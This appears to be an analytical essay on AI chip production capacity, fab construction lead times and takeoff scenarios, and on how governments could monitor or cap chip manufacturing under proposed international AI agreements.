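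Existing fabs could make more AI chips than they do now. TSMC's N3 and N2 lines should have capacity for about 270,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If they made only large AI chips, with 60 per wafer and two thirds of them working, they would produce nearly 11 million working chips a month. The world has about 20.2 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI data cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). TSMC could match that in about two months, or four if each processor needs two large chips.

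In practice, phones and laptops need many of those wafers, and memory and packaging would run out long before TSMC reached such numbers. The American think tank CNAS (2026) already sees chip production replacing electricity as the tightest limit on companies that want more computing power. But in an emergency, existing fabs could make far more AI chips than they do now.

Better chip designs can also help quickly, because existing fabs can often make them immediately. Software can improve without new chips, and may have the most room to do so. Forethought guesses that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits, compared with a million times for chip technology. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. The software figure is especially uncertain, because more than half of it (on a logarithmic scale) comes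 from a guess about how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain does.

### When software gains run out

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip technology and finally chip production. AI companies can easily collect data on their own software work. Experts at other companies hold much of the knowledge about making chips and pass it on in person. Testing that knowledge requires physical experiments. Building and running fabs also takes many kinds of manual work.

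Forethought finds three scenarios fairly plausible:

- **Gradual:** Better software and chip technology aren't enough to make progress accelerate. AI, robots and fabs have to grow together, at first about as fast as AI progressed from 2020 to 2024. Growth later becomes extremely fast.
- **Bumpy:** Software quickly becomes about a thousand times more efficient, then improves more slowly. Progress picks up again once there are much better chips or many more of them.
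- **Rapid:** Software becomes at least a million times more efficient within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip production before the software gains run out.

Fab lead times limit progress from the start in the gradual scenario and help determine how long the slow period lasts in the bumpy one. In the rapid scenario, they matter only if AI can't shorten them fast enough.

That last condition is hard to meet. Under the earlier estimates, developing a new chipmaking process would take 11 to 16 months, and ramping up the first fab that uses it would take another 5 to 8. Software gains would therefore have to last at least 16 months after superhuman AI and capable robots arrived, unless better designs and a larger share of existing wafers filled the gap. Some slowdown between the software and hardware gains seems likely, though it might be mild.

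In the long run, fabs don't seem to tightly limit computing power. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, estimate that a shortage of skilled people will probably keep the cumulative total below 10^36 operations by 2034. This limit is very loose. If today's 20.2 million chips each performed 10^15 operations a second and total computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the cumulative total would reach only around 1% of the limit by the end of 2034.

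### A fab started in December 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their most important evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

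Suppose a company starts a fab in December 2026:

| Lead time | Date of full output |
|---|---|
| 4–5 years, Epoch AI's estimate for a new fab | December 2030 to December 2031 |
| 34–52 months, the earlier estimate for a copied fab in Taiwan with permits and tools ready | October 2029 to April 2031 |
| 12–18 months, a compressed lead time | December 2027 to June 2028 |

At present lead times, the fab would reach full output two to five years after the AI arrived. Even with the compressed lead time, it would probably be too late to help create that AI.

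A fab started today can't be built in the compressed lead time, because that lead time assumes robots can do all the physical work. AI that automates white-collar work would bring only cognitive automation. If such AI arrived at the start of 2028, a new fab in Taiwan begun then would take 22 to 34 months, reaching full output between November 2029 and November 2030. A fab started today could be finished about as soon without help from AI, so a company that expects to need more chips has little reason to wait.

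These conclusions don't depend on the exact forecast. Even in the slowest of the simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues, AI becomes able to replace the best researchers in mid-2028, more than a year before a normal fab started today would reach full output.

New fabs could still affect an uneven takeoff. If software gains ran out in mid-2028, fabs started today would reach full output 16 to 34 months after that. Fabs started in mid-2028 would take 34 to 52 months at present speeds, or 12 to 18 months with capable robots, so faster construction could save years.

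### How much chip supply is already settled

At Taiwan's current pace, a fab had to break ground by about February 2025 to reach full output by the end of 2027. It is too late to add an ordinary new fab by that date, but companies can still move tools, finish empty buildings and get more output from existing lines.

Supply for 2028 is also largely settled. TSMC is building or equipping five leading-edge fabs outside Tainan, and plans to start production at two N3 fabs in Tainan in 2027 and 2028. If each adds 25,000 wafers a month, TSMC's N3 and N2 capacity will grow by only 65% in two years, even if all seven reach full output by the end of 2028. At the recent rate, the world's AI computing power would grow 11-fold in that time. New fabs would provide a factor of 1.65, so better chips and a larger share of wafers for AI would have to provide a further factor of more than six.

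Past decisions can also leave a company short of capacity. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Intel could not have got those fabs running within a few months, however much it spent.

The essay *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* similarly argues that in a fast takeoff, the location of the important chips is already settled, so policies on building fabs matter over the next decade but not before 2028. This is right for new fabs, but governments could still influence who gets the chips from existing ones.

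### Why fabs could give governments time

The same delay could help governments regulate AI. The argument has five premises:

1. **Few companies can make leading-edge chips.** TSMC made 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). Newcomers such as Rapidus and Terafab could reduce that share, but it will take them years.
2. **Leading-edge fabs are hard to hide.** They need thousands of construction workers, more than a thousand tools and about as much electricity as a small city.
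3. **They take years to build.** This is true today, but an existing fab can switch to AI chips without any construction.
4. **Governments can see new fabs coming.** Construction is visible from space, and chipmakers order EUV machines years ahead. Public announcements can come much later.
5. **Governments can use that time to act.** They would have to agree on what the fab means and what to do about it.

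The first four premises are mostly true today, while the fifth is much less certain. The argument also works only if dangerous AI needs chips from new fabs. If better software is enough to make AI dangerous, a government watching construction sites would get no warning.

### Proposals to monitor or limit chip production

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief, calls computing power one of the most promising areas for checking what AI developers do. Several proposals for such checks start with the fabs.

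The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs but let people keep using existing AI. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from the fab to a monitored data centre, and any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

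The treaty restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but the treaty's executive council would have to approve any sale of equipment unanimously. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, whereas equipment can keep producing more of them for much longer. Without this rule, a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

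The council could also cap annual world production of AI chips, to give other countries more time to respond if a member broke the agreement and tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. That estimate would be much less reassuring if robots became capable. In the earlier example, building a new supply chain took 25 to 30 months under full automation, assuming that experienced companies cooperated.

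*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists similar measures: watching for new fabs, restricting EUV machines and silicon wafers, inspecting fabs and limiting their output. Governments could also shut fabs down and use satellite images and electricity data to check that they stay shut. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates physical inspections of fabs as highly feasible within a year.

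Inspectors can count wafers more easily than they can check what is on them. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single method protects chips well enough against tampering, and suggests neutral verifiers because chipmakers guard their secrets.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Six include tracking chip production and three include fab inspections, so many of them rely on there being few chipmakers. Only two include production caps.

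AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, partly by slowing software research. One commenter preferred to heavily restrict the supply of computing power and let software research continue, and thought this alone could often provide 15 to 30 years of delay. That estimate seems optimistic if software keeps improving quickly.

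Ordinary computers could also become a problem for chip regulation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the *AI 2040* plan suggests tradable production limits or redesigned consumer chips if output of consumer hardware seems likely to reach about twice its current level. A boom in fab construction could make that happen sooner.

### Enough chips may already exist

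The existing stock of chips is a serious problem for any policy that covers only fabs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that today's chips might be enough to train dangerous AI, even if inspectors tracked every new one. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in the four years it takes to build and ramp up a fab.

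Even a complete halt to chip production wouldn't offset this. If a fifth of all AI chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, software progress at that rate would still make the remaining chips 2.4 times as useful every year.

The best reply is to combine limits on new chips with tracking of old ones and restrictions on some software research. Finding most of the old chips seems feasible. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the *AI 2040* plan estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. That would still leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million missing.

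Satellites can usually find data centres with at least 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because their cooling equipment is easy to see. A hundred such chips fit in a shipping container. If software keeps improving threefold a year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need 10,000 in about two years and 100 in a little over six years. The reply therefore works for a few years, or longer if governments can slow software research.

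### Faster construction would shorten the warning

Governments need time to prepare as well as to notice. Suppose they take a year to set up fab inspections and then another 120 days, the limit in the draft treaty, to register existing chips and move them into monitored data centres. That makes about 16 months, without any time for negotiations. The table compares this with the earlier estimates for copied fabs in Taiwan, counting from groundbreaking to full output:

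| Case | Warning from construction | Time left after 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 34–52 months | 18–36 months |
| Cognitive automation | 22–34 months | 6–18 months |
| Full automation | 12–20 months | At most 4 months |
| Full automation with new technology | 6–10 months | None |

Governments would have less warning than the time to full output, because the fab would produce some chips before then. Under cognitive automation, they could still wait to prepare until they saw unusual construction, though they would have little time to negotiate. Under full automation, they would need inspectors and rules in place before the first robots arrived on site.

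A large expansion would give governments more warning than a single new fab, because ASML and its suppliers would have to build new plants before they could equip hundreds of extra fabs. Governments could watch those plants and the orders for mirrors and polishing machines. In the earlier example, the first EUV machines from such an expansion took about 18 months, even with full automation.

New technology makes regulating chips harder because much of the work on a new process could happen in laboratories that look like any others. If the new process didn't use EUV, inspectors might not know which equipment orders to watch, so they would need access to the research.

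### Smaller fabs could be harder to find

A small fab could still make a dangerous number of chips. At 40 working AI chips per wafer, the fab in the earlier example, which has one EUV machine, would produce 160,000 chips a month, enough for a very large data centre.

But such a fab would be hard to keep secret today. It would need about 280 tools, a steady supply of chemicals, and roughly 16 megawatts of electricity if its power use grew in proportion to output. It would also need one of only a few hundred EUV machines in the world, and ASML knows where it delivered them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden fabs for frontier AI chips infeasible today and probably for the next few years.

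They expect hidden fabs to become feasible as AI needs fewer and simpler chips. But by then, data centres would be even harder for governments to find than the fabs, because they would be smaller. This reply is convincing as long as chipmaking needs large, rare machines. Compact tools that work without EUV would weaken it, especially if robots could make them in ordinary factories.

### Rival states may race instead of cooperating

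A government that sees a rival building fabs might respond by building its own. China has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres in which 80% of the chips would be domestic (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*). The plan runs to 2028, but China may not be able to make enough chips by then.

In an AI race, governments can't move faster than their chip supply allows, which gives them time to negotiate. Because fabs are visible, each side can also check whether the other is keeping an agreement.

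But the ability to check an agreement doesn't make governments want one. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* mainly criticizes the plan for assuming the political change it depends on. It notes that the plan's own estimates are only a 3–15% chance of happening and about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Long lead times give governments more time to change their minds, but this objection remains largely unanswered.

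### Who gains influence if fabs set the pace

If software alone drives takeoff, Forethought expects power to go to whoever already owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms, probably the United States and perhaps a single company. If progress also needs better chip technology, countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence. If it needs many more fabs, power would spread further, to countries that can expand their industry quickly. Forethought mentions China and Saudi Arabia, and thinks authoritarian countries might have an advantage because they can permit construction more easily.

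Under cognitive automation, the companies and countries that already have fabs, EUV machines and skilled workers would be in the strongest position. China could put up fab buildings quickly but still couldn't buy EUV machines. Full automation would make plentiful robots, energy and land more valuable, but only once the supply of chipmaking tools had grown. Until then, ASML and Zeiss would keep their bargaining power, and the Dutch and German governments could influence who got their products.

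If superhuman AI invented a way to make chips without those companies, whoever controlled the AI would regain much of that influence. They would still need factories, materials and permission to build, so governments with suitable sites could bargain with them. An AI company that already owned fabs, as Musk hopes to with Terafab, would depend less on other chipmakers during the transition.
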